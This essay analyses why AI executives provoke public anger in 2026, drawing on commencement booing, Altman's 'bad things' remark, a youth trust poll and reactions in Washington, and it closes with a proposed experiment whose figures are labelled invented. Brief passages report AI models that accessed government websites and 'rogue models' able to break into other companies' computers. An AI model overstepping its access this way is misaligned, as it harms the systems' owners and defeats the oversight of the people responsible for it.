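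None of the speakers booed at graduation ceremonies in May ran a leading AI developer, though the booing is often cited against AI's leaders. At the University of Central Florida on May 8, graduates booed when the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield called AI "the next industrial revolution." *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reports that the same audience cheered when she recalled that AI hadn't been a factor in their lives a few years earlier. The graduates seem to have been reacting more to AI than to Caulfield's manner.

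The next day, the record executive Scott Borchetta told booing graduates in Tennessee to "deal with it." He then called AI a tool and urged them to make it work for them, but "deal with it" was still a dismissive answer to people worried about finding a job.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was booed repeatedly at the University of Arizona on May 15 even though he tried to sympathize with graduates. Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reports that he told them he could hear them and called their fears "rational." But he told them that when someone offers a seat on a rocket ship, "you do not ask which seat," according to Aftermath. That remark fits badly with his advice that they help shape AI. Some students were also protesting over separate allegations against him, which he denies, so the booing can't show that sympathy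 never works.

Students who used the phrase "tone deaf" had practical complaints too. One Arizona graduate told Hollingsworth and Gecker that her university had discouraged and punished students for using AI, then invited a speaker who championed it. A graduate of Marquette University in Milwaukee had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the advertisements asked applicants to "collaborate with AI," which most of her classes had banned.

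Two other ceremonies show this more clearly. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes how an AI system at Glendale Community College in Arizona read out the wrong names and skipped some graduates. The audience booed when the college's president explained what had gone wrong, though she wasn't praising AI. Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) recounts how Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak won applause in Michigan on May 1 by telling graduates they had "actual intelligence." Wozniak is unusually popular, but he was also praising the students instead of the technology.

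Altman made the most damaging remark by a developer's chief executive in a Politico interview that circulated in early October. He said the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefit of this technology." He was answering a question about how OpenAI's approach to safety differed from Anthropic's, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) explained that he meant misuse, scams and hacks. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he also said people should not accept catastrophic risks.

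In context, Altman was making an ordinary argument about harms and benefits, much like the one for allowing cars despite road deaths. But the main objection still stands. The people who lose their savings to an AI scam may not be those who gain from the technology, and they didn't get to decide whether the trade was worthwhile. Slovic's research suggests that people find this kind of risk especially hard to accept.

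Brockman's comments after the midterms also sound better in full. To show that he understood what living near an unpopular facility is like, he recalled a sugar beet factory near his hometown in North Dakota that smelled terrible but brought jobs. In the same interview, he spoke of "death becoming a choice" as something AI might make possible, and predicted real progress against disease within 12 to 18 months. But residents worried about their power bills had asked for something much smaller and sooner.

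### Trust in nine executives

In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. It gave them the names of nine technology leaders and asked which ones they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) listed the results:

| Leader | Company | Share who trust him (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
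| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Between 26 and 29 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19 |

Each of the nine leaders was trusted by fewer than four in ten respondents. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg means little. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* reported that about 75% distrusted Altman, but *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported 69%, as did TechSpot.

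What a company does may matter more to young people than how its chief executive talks, although the survey didn't ask for reasons. Amodei came seventh, even though he has warned about AI's dangers more than most of the other leaders in the ranking. Palantir's two leaders came last, and TechSpot pointed to the company's work on deportation, military targeting and Israel's war in Gaza.

Some respondents may not have known who these people were. The reported shares for trust and distrust add up to about 100%, so almost no one is counted as having no opinion. In a January poll of adults from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, 47% viewed Altman favorably and 40% viewed Zuckerberg favorably. A respondent who has never heard of Amodei may answer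 "don't trust" because she doesn't trust technology executives in general. Such answers are still bad news for the industry, but they are weak evidence of how Amodei comes across.

### Washington's complaints

Members of both parties have begun to treat AI executives as a political problem. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, who said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Lawmakers complained that executives promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

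Democrats saw an opportunity. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Curi that his party should make an issue of the industry's political money and data centers and "go on offense to protect workers and kids." Representative Ro Khanna of California cited Altman's "bad things" remark as a reason not to trust billionaires with decisions about safety. Senator Bernie Sanders had already shared a clip of it to attack Altman, according to The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026). Sanders had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence before the interview, so the remark publicized a position he already held.

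Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to object to his "panic-inducing commentary." Unlike Khanna, who wanted the people raising the alarm to have less power, Moreno wanted them to sound less alarming. A company could satisfy him by giving fewer speeches, without making its models safer.

Curi also reported that administration officials were angry with Anthropic for saying too little. Amodei had attended the September meeting with President Trump without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. One official said Anthropic was "hiding the ball." Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic failed to share information,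 and better wording wouldn't have fixed that.

By late October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were targets of a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. An investigation can lead to binding orders, so it could matter far more than a senator's insult. But safety incidents and business practices could have prompted it even if no one minded the executives' tone.

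### Whether executives should warn about catastrophe

Many people find talk of catastrophe from AI companies both frightening and convenient for the companies. A warning that a product could end civilization also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors, and it can support rules that favor established companies. The New Republic argues that for years Altman and Amodei alternated between warnings of extinction and of mass job losses while ignoring the price of food and housing. A listener who hears an executive predict disaster and then announce a stronger model may reasonably conclude that he either doesn't believe the warning or is reckless.

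Some of this criticism comes from inside the industry. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* that Zuckerberg wrote a 6,500-word essay calling it "surprising" to hear so much doom from AI developers. Wilkins dismissed the essay as an attempt to solve a real problem with cheerful messages. Zuckerberg's complaint deserves an answer, but Meta competes with the companies he was criticizing and benefits if the public worries less.

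The case for AI leaders speaking out about risks is that outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they had little chance of discovering in advance that one might break into other companies' computers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described how OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about rogue models turned their leaders' essays from thought exercises into an urgent policy dispute. Silence can also be more self-serving than alarm. Cigarette companies publicly denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, long after their own researchers had good reason to think it did.

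Warnings about catastrophe don't seem to reduce people's other concerns about AI. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested news headlines, however, and people may react differently to the same warning from someone who is selling AI.

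Warnings also don't reliably produce laws. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the industry was urgently warning of harm while Washington did little. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) had pointed out in April that executives were bringing sweeping plans to a Congress that often fails to pass technology laws. Executives may feel they have done their duty by warning of harm, while lawmakers wait for a bill they can defend to voters.

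The public would lose useful information if executives stopped talking, but it could do without some of their predictions. If a company reports that a model entered a particular government website on a particular date, officials can check the claim and fix the problem. They can do much less with a prediction that AI might kill everyone, even if it is correct. Laws like California's already require some incident reports. If such laws set strict deadlines and gave outsiders access to the evidence, the public would depend less on whether executives chose to speak and how well they did it.

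Listeners can also judge a general warning by what the speaker gives up. An executive who says AI is dangerous and delays a profitable model gives better evidence of sincerity than one who only publishes an essay. The delay makes it less likely that the warning is marketing, though it doesn't prove that the executive is right about the danger.

### Jobs, bills and power

The public's real complaints may be about jobs and electricity bills, which a change in executives' manner wouldn't fix. Quinnipiac University found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the CNBC survey, 45% of young adults thought AI would hurt their careers and 10% thought it would help. Hollingsworth and Gecker reported in May that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. The New Republic cited a projection that household electricity rates in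 Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, could rise by up to 25% by 2030.

Changes in public opinion also fit this objection. Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came well before the remarks that offended people in 2026. People in other countries are more hopeful about AI, even though they can hear the same executives. They probably hear those executives less often than Americans do, but the difference in attitudes suggests that local conditions matter.

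Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* makes a similar argument about young people, who worry that AI will take jobs and weaken creative thinking and relationships. Better messaging wouldn't address those fears unless the products or the rules changed too.

Distrust may even result from disliking a technology. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this on British attitudes to genetically modified food in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005). Their results fit better with people's general view of the food shaping their trust in regulators than with the reverse. If the same is true of AI, someone who has lost a job to software will find Altman arrogant whatever he says, and coaching him would change very little.

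Some executives may also sound out of touch because they are sincerely more optimistic than most people about AI's long-term effect on jobs. The New Republic cited Stanford University figures in which 73% of AI experts were positive about that effect, compared with 23% of the public. An executive who shares the experts' view can offend an audience by stating it. Even if he is right about the long run, he may have no good answer for a graduate who needs work this year.

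The objection is weaker on questions of power, where manner and substance are hard to separate. Michigan Public cited a Quinnipiac finding that only 5% of Americans thought the people or organizations leading AI development represented their interests. Altman's remark about bad things offended people partly because his company's decisions affect them, and few would have cared if a philosophy professor had said it.

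Jobs, bills and power probably explain most of the anger. Executives' remarks seem more likely to affect who people blame and when politicians act, as they did in GM's case.

### When tact lowers the pressure

A more tactful leader could make the public worse off if people relaxed while the company carried on as before. Bullock and colleagues found less support for restrictions among people who trusted AI companies. They also cited studies of other industries in which people who distrusted business tended to support stricter rules on fossil fuels and pollution. These are correlations, but they suggest that a developer could weaken demand for a testing law by becoming better liked.

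A likable executive may also attract less attention, which would help the company because business usually does best in negotiations the public isn't watching. Altman's remark at least told voters what he thought, so they could argue with it. A more tactful executive could hold the same view about acceptable harm and never say it in public.

Tact can also be a sign that a company has listened. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which gave residents more information and made the companies seem friendlier. People can tell whether a company has listened by looking for a change that would still matter if the executive resigned, such as an outside auditor's right to publish a critical report.

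### Separating tone from substance

An experiment could test how much tone matters. Researchers would show several thousand people a short statement about a powerful new model from the head of an invented AI company. A random half would read a respectful version, and the rest a dismissive one. A random half of each group would learn that the company had agreed to let independent testers block the release, and the rest that it had refused. The facts about the model, its risks and its effect on jobs would stay the same. Afterward, everyone would say whether they supported a law requiring such tests.

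The results might look like these invented figures:

| Share who support a testing law (%) | Company accepts outside tests | Company refuses outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respectful statement | 50 | 62 |
| Dismissive statement | 54 | 66 |

Here a dismissive tone raises support for a law by 4 points and a company's refusal to accept tests raises it by 12, so substance would matter three times as much as tone. If respectful wording instead lowered support to 50% even when the company refused the tests, that would confirm the fear that companies can win over the public by being charming instead of safe.

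Researchers would need about 4,800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. They should also give participants a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator or donating part of their payment, because mild annoyance in a survey may not lead to action. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. Another group could read about the model with no statement, which would help show whether executives do better by keeping quiet.

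No published experiment seems to have tested whether it matters that AI executives seem out of touch. The closest is *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), in which Sandman and colleagues had people read invented news stories about a chemical spill. Readers thought the spill was riskier when officials behaved secretively and residents were angry, while extra technical detail made little difference. The effect on what readers said they would do was weaker. The stories also changed the officials' behavior and the residents' anger together, so readers may have been responding to either one.
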